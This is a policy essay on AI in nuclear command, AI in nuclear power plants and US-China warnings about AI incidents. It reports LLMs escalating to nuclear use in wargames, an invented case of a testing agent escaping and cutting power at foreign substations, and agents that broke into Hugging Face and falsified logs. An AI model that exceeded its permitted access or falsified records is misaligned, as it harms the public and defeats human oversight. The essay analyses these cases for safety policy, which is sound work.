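An AI tool that only detects more real launches barely makes an alarm more credible. Cutting false alarms a thousandfold makes it much more credible, and so does adding an independent sensor. However, much of the second sensor's benefit disappears if the two sensors share even a modest part of their errors, as they might if the same model processed the data from both. An early example of shared error came in November 1979, when a training scenario got into NORAD's live computers and the displays showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers found the mistake by checking directly with the satellite and radar operators, who saw nothing; a display that had already merged all the data would not have helped them.

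In a crisis, AI can affect a leader's expectations as well as the alarms the leader receives. If a false intelligence report persuades a government that war is likely, the next ordinary false alarm will seem about as likely to be real as false.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied the advice stage by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues. Copies of a single model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day every nation chose from 27 kinds of action, from waiting or negotiating to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.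 All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up their arms. Nuclear use was rare. The most dangerous model was a version of GPT-4 without the safety training that OpenAI gives its public products. All five models are now obsolete, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included accidents that could make an action more escalatory than the one the model had chosen.

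At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever surrendered or made a major concession. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when there was a deadline. This result is the most relevant to nuclear command and control because a missile warning always comes with a deadline.

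The 95% figure is weak evidence of how likely a real AI adviser would be to recommend nuclear use. It comes from 21 games with one set of rules, so a different scoring system or set of instructions could change it a lot. The models knew that nobody would die. They also played as heads of state, whereas a real government would more likely use them as advisers to a person who could ignore them. These are reasons to repeat the experiment with new models, human decision-makers and varied rules before drawing policy conclusions.

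Payne's games also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and teams simulated by language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the simulated teams made broadly similar choices, but the simulated teams could be more aggressive and were strongly affected by changes to the scenario. Human players have also escalated to nuclear war, as in Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon war game in which limited nuclear strikes grew into an all-out exchange.

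These studies are much more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting behaviour. A military that wants a model to advise commanders could give it the same facts many times, with and without a deadline, and see whether its advice changes. If it recommends waiting when it has an hour and striking when it has five minutes, the deadline is affecting its advice.

### The case for AI in the warning system

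Arguments for AI start from the fact that existing systems also fail. People and simple software caused the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, says governments think more accurate processing could reduce human bias, improve early warning, cut false alarms and perhaps prevent an accidental launch. The table supports this argument in principle. A tool that recognised sunlight on clouds without hiding real launches would have made the 1983 alarm much less likely.

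It is difficult to prove that an AI warning system works. To show with 95% confidence that it raises fewer than one false alarm in a million hours, its owner would need to run it for about three million hours, or more than 340 years, without a single false alarm. Engineers can speed this up by replaying old sensor data and simulating new threats, but then the result is only as good as the simulations. Older software has the same problem, but engineers can read its rules and trace why it raised an alarm, which is much harder with a large neural network.

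AI could also give leaders more time by shortening the checks before the president joins the call, or by giving the kind of early notice VanHerck described, which would reveal an opponent's preparations days before a launch. Whether leaders would benefit depends on how governments used the time saved. They could leave it to the president, or plan for a faster response and give the president the same few minutes as before. Mennesson and Harjani fear that rapid output will leave less room for deliberation and diplomacy. Early notice also carries a risk, since a country that sees an opponent preparing may start its own preparations, which the opponent's software will also detect.

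Even a perfect rule for AI in NC3 would not remove the danger from its use in targeting. In Saltini's comparison, American and Chinese sources expect AI to make targeting more accurate. If AI helped one country find another's mobile missiles or submarines, the second country might fear losing them in a first strike and decide to launch at the earliest warning.

### Three possible limits

Governments could agree on any of three limits, which differ greatly in scope.

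- Launch limit: only a person may decide to use nuclear weapons.
- Input limit: people must also control every action that informs the decision, including detection, assessment and advice.
- AI-free limit: no AI anywhere in NC3.

Petrov's case shows how these limits differ. If he had passed the alarm up as real and the Soviet leadership had ordered a launch, the launch limit would have been respected, because a human would have decided. The input limit would have required someone in his position with the information and authority to question the machine. The AI-free limit might have made no difference, because ordinary programming was enough to produce the 1983 alarm, and Mennesson and Harjani use "AI" for systems trained on large amounts of data, not those that follow pre-programmed rules.

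In the Biden-Xi statement of 16 November 2024, China and the United States agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could automate both the warning of an attack and the advice given to leaders without violating the statement. It is important because it is the only one of these texts on which two rival nuclear powers agreed.

Britain and France go further. They promise "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). This is close to the input limit, but each government decides which actions are "critical". A government could classify a program that discards most satellite signals before any officer sees them as critical or as routine filtering. The United States used almost the same words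 in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and in a joint paper with Britain and France that year. It also put a similar sentence in the first version of its political declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left it out of the version that other countries endorsed in November.

Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, which Joe Biden signed in December 2024, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It lists the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The section therefore concentrates on what happens from the president's decision onwards and largely leaves out warning and advice, where AI is more likely to appear. Unlike the other texts, it is part of a statute, but it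 is a statement of policy and sets no penalty for breaking it.

General Assembly resolution 80/23 combines the launch limit with a broad version of the input limit. The Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", which assumes that some NC3 systems will contain AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not autonomously initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons. The request to inform relevant forums is voluntary and without prejudice to national security, so states may decide how much to disclose.

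| Text | Launch limit | Input limit | AI-free limit | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Political |
| British-French formula | Yes | For "critical" actions | No | Political |
| US section 1638 | Yes, for carrying out the president's decision | No | No | Statement of policy in US law |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Yes, in general terms | No | Recommendation |
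| Call by ban-treaty parties, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Unclear | No | Political |

No government has accepted the AI-free limit in any of these texts, and it would be hard to draft. NC3 includes ordinary communications networks, where machine learning may already filter malicious traffic or predict equipment failures. A total ban would forbid those uses along with the dangerous ones. Checking compliance would also require inspecting some of the most secret computers in the world, and even a launch pledge is hard to verify. A more practical rule might ban AI only from a few functions, such as authenticating the launch order, and require at least one warning channel to stay free of it. An independent channel of that kind was decisive in the table of alarms.

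### Why the nuclear-armed states didn't support the resolution

The First Committee approved Mexico's draft resolution on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

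France, Britain and the United States said they couldn't support a text that ignored the potential benefits of AI for NC3. The resolution does omit them, mentioning only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification. But this omission seems a weak reason to oppose a principle that Britain and France had already proclaimed. Mennesson and Harjani think that the opponents wanted to avoid creating expectations about their behaviour, even through a non-binding resolution. The text supports this reading, because it covers whole command systems, while the British and French promise covers "critical" actions, and it invites governments to publish policies that others could then hold them to.

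Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly took it up. That would limit the discussion to those who know how the systems work, but it would exclude the other countries that would suffer from their mistakes. China abstained, although its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers. Abstaining let it avoid opposing a principle that Xi had endorsed a year before.

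Pakistan raised two more specific objections. It said the resolution did not address risks beyond NC3, which could include the use of AI to hunt for missiles, and did not account for differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and what they disclose about them. The second objection is serious for a country with a smaller arsenal and a larger neighbour, because information about its procedures may be more useful to an enemy. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India, that neighbour, will automate its NC3 in the short to medium term, because India prioritises political control of nuclear weapons.

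The United States has a broader objection to UN rules on military AI. Klare reports that, in explaining its vote against a companion resolution on military AI, the United States warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". A government that objects to general discussions of military AI is unlikely to welcome a demand about its nuclear weapons.

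### The subject in 2026

Resolution 80/23 put the issue on the Assembly's agenda for the autumn of 2026. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty forum for nuclear weapons, ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, even after its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House.

At the Assembly's disarmament debate on 19 October, India endorsed the launch limit. Its representative, Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, said "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" and that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The United States said the UN was the wrong forum for debating "superintelligence" in the military domain, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre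 numérique et IA militaire*. No vote on a successor to resolution 80/23 appears to have been reported by early December, so the 2025 figures remain the best measure of governments' positions. India's statement suggests that a narrower text might win over at least one state that abstained.

The strongest recent demand came from countries without nuclear weapons. At the first review conference of the nuclear ban treaty, the 75 parties agreed on 4 December that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase the risks of nuclear weapons, and called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026) reports that 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty also attended, along with 46 observers. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. Although the parties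 want to abolish nuclear weapons, they are not reported to have asked for AI to be kept out of nuclear command and early-warning systems entirely.

The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, made a separate promise when they met in Shenzhen in November. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985, and said they would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reports that they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Daryl Kimball of the US-based Arms Control Association welcomed the reaffirmation but said that much more than rhetoric was needed.

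The dialogue, if it takes place, would meet Russia's condition that nuclear-armed states talk first. The participants could start with the launch limit, which two of the three governments have already accepted, and ask Russia to join. They could then name one or two functions that each would keep AI out of, without describing their systems. Perry World House thinks agreements in this area are more feasible than the speed of AI development suggests, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly. The Trump-Xi understanding on human involvement in military AI decisions, reached at the same gathering, doesn't include Russia.

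## AI in nuclear power plants

Countries ought to find it easier to agree on rules for AI in civilian reactors than in nuclear weapons. Regulators already inspect civilian reactors, the main safety principles are public, and keeping cooling designs secret gives no country a military advantage. The industry is also adopting AI slowly, as the IAEA notes, so governments could still agree on limits before companies sell products that would violate them. Those limits would have to depend on what the AI is connected to, because an AI that searches manuals needs very different rules from one connected to the equipment that stops a chain reaction.

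### Five ways to connect AI to a plant

The best-known use is Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool that finds and summarises documents at Diablo Canyon, a California plant owned by the utility Pacific Gas & Electric. The plant's staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, according to Maureen Zawalick, a company executive quoted in The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). Zawalick told Business Insider (2026) that gathering the paperwork for one valve repair would typically have taken about 180 days, and that a team of the same size could do it within 40 using the tool. These figures come from a satisfied customer rather than an independent measurement.

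Zawalick calls the tool a "copilot", not a "decision-maker". Trey Lauderdale, who runs its developer, Atomic Canyon, told The Markup that he firmly opposes letting AI run a nuclear plant at present. But executives at the two companies told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct role in plant operations. Even a search tool can do harm if it returns an outdated procedure and a technician follows it. The obvious protection is to show the original document beside every summary.

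The second use is predicting when equipment needs maintenance. Software learns the normal temperature, flow and vibration of a pump and flags departures from them, so that staff can repair the pump before it fails. The IAEA reports that some utilities have moved from maintaining equipment on a fixed schedule to repairing it based on its condition, and mentions a monitoring centre at Ontario Power Generation in Canada. AI also helps inspectors look for cracks. In a field trial at an American plant, a tool from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, cut the time needed to analyse inspection data from four days to four hours.

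AI for advising operators is less advanced. Engineers at some boiling water reactors use a model that predicts how much moisture the steam will carry to the turbine, which helps them plan refuelling and adjust operations. They have days to consider its predictions. The IAEA describes a system that diagnoses faults early for control room crews, who may have minutes to respond, but researchers had tested it only on a full-scale simulator. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2025) observes that most earlier AI applications in the industry suited only specific, detailed scenarios.

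Nobody appears to have publicly documented a case of AI directly controlling non-safety equipment, such as a turbine or an ordinary feedwater pump, at an operating power reactor. The nearest example is from fusion research, where DeepMind and Swiss physicists used a neural network in 2022 to control the magnets of an experimental machine in Lausanne. That machine generates no electricity and can't melt down. There is also no known case of AI controlling a reactor's safety system. Many plants run their protection systems on software, but it follows fixed rules that engineers can read.

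| Use of AI | Real example | How an error could reach the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | Diablo Canyon | Staff follow a wrong or outdated document |
| Maintenance prediction | Ontario Power Generation | Staff postpone a repair that the plant needed |
| Advice to operators | Moisture forecasts for planners; simulator tests for the control room | The crew acts on a wrong diagnosis |
| Control of non-safety equipment | None known at a power reactor | A pump or valve moves wrongly and disturbs the reactor |
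| Control of a safety system | None known | The reactor doesn't shut down or cool when it must |

Errors in the upper rows can also affect the lower ones. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), gives the example of an AI system that studies a turbine's maintenance records and recommends doing less work on it. The turbine then breaks down more often, and because each breakdown can force the reactor to shut down, the protection system has to act more often. If that system fails once in every 10,000 times it must act, and it must act five times a year instead of once, the yearly chance of failure rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000, even though the AI is not connected to it. The regulators therefore sort AI uses both by how serious a failure would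 be and by how much the AI decides on its own.

### Protections that a connection could weaken

A reactor continues to produce heat after the chain reaction stops, so a plant must keep cooling it even when other equipment fails. Engineers assume that any single component may fail, and rely on several protections to prevent one failure from causing an accident.

The first is independent backup. A protection system typically measures an important quantity, such as pressure, through four separate channels, and shuts the reactor down when any two show a dangerous value. One broken sensor therefore can't prevent a shutdown or cause one. Channels of the same design may share a hidden flaw, so some plants add a second system built differently. Britain's Sizewell B, which started up in 1995, has a computer-based protection system and another that uses magnetic logic instead of software. Copies of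 one AI model running in every channel would have the same blind spots, and a flaw in that model could also affect every other reactor that uses it.

Plants also separate the networks that run equipment from office networks and the internet. In 2003 a computer worm got into the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and disabled a safety display for almost five hours while the reactor was already shut down. In 2008 the Hatch plant in Georgia was shut down for 48 hours after an engineer updated a business computer that exchanged data with a control system. The update reset some data, and the safety systems responded as if the cooling water level had fallen. Neither case involved AI, but an AI tool that uses data from both networks would require the same kind of connection.

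A one-way data link reduces the danger by letting readings leave the plant while physically blocking commands from returning, however capable the outside software becomes. One common design has a light transmitter on the plant's side of a fibre and only a receiver on the other. However, the link can't stop an operator from acting on a wrong recommendation shown on a screen, or staff from carrying infected files into the plant on a memory stick.

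The last protection is that equipment should fail into a safe state. In many pressurised water reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the power fails, the magnets release the rods, which fall and stop the chain reaction. This works well for obvious failures, such as a cut cable or a dead computer. But an AI system can produce a plausible but wrong value while appearing to work, and a design that responds only to a lost signal won't detect it.

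### What current texts require

The 2024 paper by CNSC, ONR and NRC is the most thoughtful of the current texts, although it is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance. The regulators advise plants to use the simplest technology that does the job, which will often mean not using AI. If a plant does use AI, they say conventional equipment should keep its outputs within a safe range, so that a wrong answer can't cause an unsafe action. Where failure would be very serious, they think a plant would find AI very hard to justify. They also discuss in detail how AI affects reactor operators, who can memorise the logic circuits behind their instruments and recognise when one malfunctions, but can't do this with a large neural network. An operator who comes to trust the AI completely no longer acts as a backup for it. This is the same automation bias that occurs with weapons.

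The newest IAEA book on the subject, from September 2025, recommends, as technical advice, isolating AI from systems such as reactor control and keeping a manual or automatic backup. The agency's design requirements, last revised in 2016, matter more here because many countries base their own rules on them. They require a plant to have a different means of performing an essential safety function if nobody can show with high confidence that the computer equipment is reliable enough for it. This requirement fits neural networks very well, although it was not written about them.

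The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no rule specifically for AI in plants. Its existing design criteria require protection systems to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state, and to be separate enough from control systems that a fault in one control component leaves protection intact. In October 2024 the NRC finished reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and found the framework "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI. The review addressed whether AI fits within the rules, which is easier to establish than whether applying them would make AI safe. Nuclear Engineering International lists some gaps, including that the guides on safety software may need complementary guidance for AI. An NRC staff group has since compared nine options for writing such guidance, according to agency slides, but in November 2026 the NRC still described work on specific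 applications as a future task. The NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* covers the agency's own use of AI, not what plants may install.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on the computers that run physical equipment at sites such as nuclear plants, water works and refineries. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with partners in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It warns that models can drift over time and that AI can bypass safety processes. It recommends designs that push selected data out of the plant over ones that give an AI system standing access, and it advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

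The EU AI Act is binding and classes as "high-risk" any AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. The rules for these systems were postponed in 2026 and are now due to apply from 2 December 2027. They will require risk management, suitable training data, automatic logs, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't mention nuclear plants, and its preamble describes safety components narrowly, as systems that directly protect people or the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. A maintenance tool could easily fall outside that description. Developers of AI for infrastructure may certify their own compliance. For a reactor, the national nuclear licence will remain the stricter test.

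China's rules on data links are unusually firm. Its regulations for power-system computers, revised in 2024, require power companies to put a certified one-way device between the networks that control production and those that handle management information. China's nuclear regulator also has design rules that closely follow the IAEA's, including the requirement for an independent means of protection. China does not appear to have published any rules specifically for AI in reactor safety systems. The government is also promoting AI in the nuclear industry, and its September 2025 plan for AI in energy includes nuclear power.

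An annex to the IAEA's book describes a design by the China Nuclear Power Engineering Company for using AI in nuclear power plants. Crews would still run the plant through its ordinary control system, while a separate AI assistant analyses data from that system and advises them. A second AI system would help with emergencies, and a third with management. The company specifies one-way data transfer to the emergency and management systems, but its description doesn't specify this for the assistant, which is the closest of the three to the controls. The company has already developed AI applications for monitoring equipment health, but the full design is still a long-term plan.

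### Thirty thousand trials

The three regulators know of no method for quantifying how often an AI component will fail, and they add that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. Part of the reason is the number of trials needed. If a protection system must fail less than once in 10,000 demands, a system that fails at exactly that rate has a 0.9999ⁿ chance of passing *n* trials in a row. That chance is still 37% after 10,000 trials, so passing them all would prove little. It falls to 5% after 29,956 trials, so an engineer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

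| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 100 demands | 300 | 470 |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 47,400 |

Running 30,000 simulated emergencies of ten minutes each would take about seven months on one simulator, and less on several. Real emergencies could not provide that many trials, because the world's reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years in total, and even one emergency per reactor per year would have produced too few.

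The trials must also resemble real demands, which is harder to ensure. Suppose 1% of real demands involve conditions that nobody thought to simulate, such as two unrelated faults at once, and the system fails every time. Its true failure rate is then one in 100, which is 100 times the limit, even if it passed all 30,000 trials. With a short conventional program, engineers can at least search the code for such conditions and test them on purpose.

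An update undermines the proof because the trials tested only the earlier version. Retraining changes many of the network's numbers at once, and a model that handles new cases better may handle some old ones worse. Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that an update has raised the failure rate to one in 100. That possibility alone adds five failures per 10,000 demands to the expected rate, which is five times the limit. They would have to run the trials again, preferably with new scenarios, because developers who reuse the same ones may tune the model to pass them. A model that keeps learning during operation has no fixed version to test.

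Freezing the model solves only part of this problem, because the plant keeps changing. Sensors age, workers replace pumps, and new fuel behaves differently from old. The IAEA calls the resulting mismatch between the plant's current data and the model's training data "data drift" and notes that ordinary operation can cause it. The three regulators give the example of a camera system trained to spot fires in an auxiliary building. If an operator moved it to a room full of safety equipment, where the lighting and machinery differ, the earlier tests would no longer show how well it works.

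Adding a simple backup system to an AI component can do more for reliability than testing alone. Suppose the AI component fails once in 100 demands and the backup fails once in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100,000 demands. Engineers could test the two systems to their individual failure rates with about 300 and 3,000 trials, far fewer than they would need to test a single system to one failure in 100,000. But if both systems read the same sensor, and it gives a false reading once in 5,000 demands, the pair can't do better than one failure in 5,000.

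### Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The main treaty on reactor safety is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which entered into force in 1996 and has more than 90 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. It covers civilian power plants on land. Each party must have a nuclear regulator, separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and must license and assess its plants. One article requires parties to take account of human performance. Another requires that the technologies in a plant be "proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis", so a government that put AI into a safety system without adequate proof would arguably breach the existing treaty.

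The convention has no inspectors and no penalties. At least every three years, each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, and the other parties read it and send written questions. The parties then meet in Vienna, where they split into groups in which each country presents its report and answers its peers. The discussions are confidential, which helps officials speak frankly but makes it harder for the public to learn which answers were poor. The parties publish a summary that they adopt by consensus.

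This works best on governments that care about their reputation among other regulators. A country can still leave out what it doesn't want to discuss, and a country that never joins faces no questions. Iran long operated its reactor at Bushehr without joining. Changing the treaty is also difficult. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the rules on preventing and limiting large releases of radioactivity. A 2015 conference couldn't agree on it and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

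The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety could address AI without amending it. They could agree that the next national reports will list every AI system that can affect a safety function, give the evidence supporting it, and describe what happens if it fails. Governments would find it much harder to deflect a foreign engineer's questions about a particular backup than a diplomat's question about responsible AI.

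### What a minimum standard could contain

Most of the parts already exist in the texts above. A minimum standard that a regulator could write into licences might have eight provisions.

1. Scope. The standard covers any component that gets its behaviour from training on data, if its output can reach plant equipment or inform a decision about a safety function. Tools that only search documents must show the original text.
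2. Safety functions. The plant must be able to shut down, cool the reactor and contain its radioactivity with every AI component switched off, and also with every AI component giving the most harmful output that its connections allow.
3. Connections. Data may leave the control networks for an AI system only through hardware that can't carry anything back.
4. Limits on control. Where AI adjusts non-safety equipment, a conventional device with fixed rules keeps each command within a range that the regulator has approved, and takes over if the AI stops responding.
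5. Evidence. The operator states the failure rate it claims, the number of trials, who designed them, and the conditions they covered.
6. Changes. The model stays fixed while in use. After an update, or when the plant moves outside the tested conditions, the equipment returns to conventional control until the operator has renewed the evidence.
7. Operators. Crews keep instruments that don't pass through the AI, and practise with deliberately wrong advice.
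8. Records. The operator logs what the AI recommended and what staff did, and reports failures to the regulator and to the system that the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency already run for sharing operating experience.

The second provision is the most important, and an inspector could test it without understanding the AI. In practice, it would keep AI from being the only thing that decides whether to shut down a reactor. It would still permit an AI monitor that can trigger a shutdown but never block one. Such a monitor might catch a fault that fixed rules miss, but it would also cause some unnecessary shutdowns, each of which puts demands on other equipment. A strict ban on AI in safety systems would be simpler to enforce, but it would also forbid this use, which might be the most valuable one.

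The provisions on evidence and changes are the least developed. The three regulators thought it unlikely that specific nuclear standards for AI would be ready in the near future. A 2023 technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, recommended a new working group to develop them. The IEC's *Nuclear facilities* (2023) gives the report's scope. Regulators have made some progress through practice exercises. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes a Nuclear Energy Agency project in which experts took AI for real-time plant monitoring through a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. The agency's list of follow-up actions includes layers of independent protection to manage the remaining risk. The IAEA's AI working group, which has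 30 member states and more than 130 experts, is a reasonable place to debate numerical requirements.

### Whether national regulators are enough

An operator can reasonably ask why AI in nuclear plants needs an international standard. National regulators can refuse a licence or close a plant, which no international body can do. In the United States that power is federal, so operators don't face 50 different reactor safety codes. Most of the rules apply to any technology, so an AI system without proven reliability should fail the same test as a badly designed pump. No publicly known nuclear accident has involved AI. Regulators also cooperate without a treaty. Besides the paper with Britain and Canada, the NRC is working with French and German organisations on using language software to analyse reports of plant events.

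This argument is convincing for document search and most maintenance tools. It is weaker for the small number of uses that touch safety functions, for three reasons. First, a regulator's strictness can change. *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026) reports that NRC guidance published in January 2026 lets the agency's staff observe, ask questions and submit input when the Energy and Defense departments review new reactor designs. This leaves the judgement to departments that also want the reactors built. In March the NRC approved a leaner inspection programme for existing plants (Nuclear News). Leaner inspections can be better if they concentrate on the equipment that matters most, and neither change concerns AI. But both show that a neighbouring country can't assume that today's level of scrutiny will last.

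Second, regulators differ in experience. The three that wrote the 2024 paper have overseen reactors for decades, and even they find AI hard to assess. A regulator licensing its country's first plant will probably depend heavily on what the foreign supplier tells it. A common minimum standard would give that regulator specific questions to ask and a reason to refuse an unsatisfactory answer.

Finally, a flaw in one AI product can affect every reactor that uses it. The three regulators note that approval of an AI system in one country doesn't oblige another to accept it. This protects each regulator's judgement, but it also means that nobody is responsible for noticing if 40 reactors in eight countries rely on the same model. Reactor suppliers have long sold the same pumps and valves to many customers, and regulators have learned to share reports of defects. A software defect could spread faster,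 because a supplier could update the model at all 40 reactors on the same afternoon.

An international minimum standard for AI in nuclear power plants would require few changes in careful countries, which would already meet most of it. The main risk is that governments treat the minimum as sufficient and use it to weaken stricter national rules. The IAEA's safety standards avoid this by leaving each country free to set stricter rules, and a standard on AI should do the same.

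## Warning another country about an AI incident

Limits on AI will sometimes fail, and the damage may fall on a country that had no part in the failure. An AI agent that gets into another state's nuclear command network, power grid or hospital system leaves much the same traces as a military hacker: foreign addresses, a misused account, and commands that nobody on site gave. The victim can usually work out what happened to its machines long before it learns why. American and Chinese security experts told The Straits Times that Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CoC Fifteenth Annual Conference Report 2026* (2026) describes participants' worries about having to establish responsibility during a fast-moving crisis while also restoring critical systems and keeping the public's confidence.

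### Two hours in an invented case

Suppose an American company sets an agent to look for security flaws in a copy of the software that runs electrical substations. The agent finds a flaw, gets out onto the internet, and tries to exploit it at a Chinese power company that uses the same software. It is 3 a.m. in Beijing and mid-afternoon in Washington, and the two governments are in a dispute over naval exercises near Taiwan.

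| Minute | Event | What Beijing knows | What Washington knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent opens circuit breakers at four substations | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | Two hospitals and a missile-warning radar switch to generators | Nobody on duty gave the commands | Nothing |
| 15 | Chinese engineers trace the connection to rented servers in Virginia | The commands came through the United States | Nothing |
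| 25 | Officers brief the Chinese leadership | Someone has cut the power to a warning radar | Nothing |
| 30 | Chinese forces raise their alert level, and automated cyber defences attack the Virginia servers | Its own steps are defensive | China is preparing its forces and attacking an American company |
| 45 | The AI company notices odd traffic and stops the agent | The intrusion has ended, for no known reason | Nothing new |
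| 70 | The company reads the agent's records and calls a federal agency | Nothing new | One agency knows the cause; the officials watching China's forces don't |
| 110 | The two groups of American officials compare notes | Nothing new | The whole story |

From minute 30 to minute 110, each government has accurate evidence that looks like an attack by the other. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University worries about the automated counter-attack. According to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*, he and his American counterpart are concerned that one side's defensive AI could respond to suspicious activity, and that the other side could mistake this for deliberate aggression and retaliate before officials know what happened. Stopping the agent at minute 45 doesn't show Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate, since a human attacker would also stop when the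 job was done.

The case gives an optimistic picture of the company. Its staff caught the agent within an hour, whereas almost twelve weeks passed between the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal and OpenAI's email about it. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company misled by falsified logs might give its government a wrong account in good faith.

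### The channel agreed in September 2026

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced the US-China incident channel in one sentence of a fact sheet, which said the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The fact sheet doesn't specify the agencies that would run the channel, the procedure, or the kinds of incident it would cover, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what sort of notice each side would give. Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, which is the best clue to the channel's purpose.

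On 10 November Bessent was still describing plans to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and he didn't say whether anything was operating (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting Donald Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", again without details (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). As of early December, nobody appears to have reported that the channel has carried a notice or has a telephone number.

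The most important missing piece is domestic reporting, because a government can't warn a rival about an accident that its own companies haven't reported. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then to agree on a threshold for telling each other. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. That is far too slow for the invented case, and the report would go to Sacramento rather than Washington. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, but that rule mainly helps the country where the damage occurs. It would have helped Beijing learn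 about the blackout, but it wouldn't make a Chinese developer report an agent that had damaged something in Ohio.

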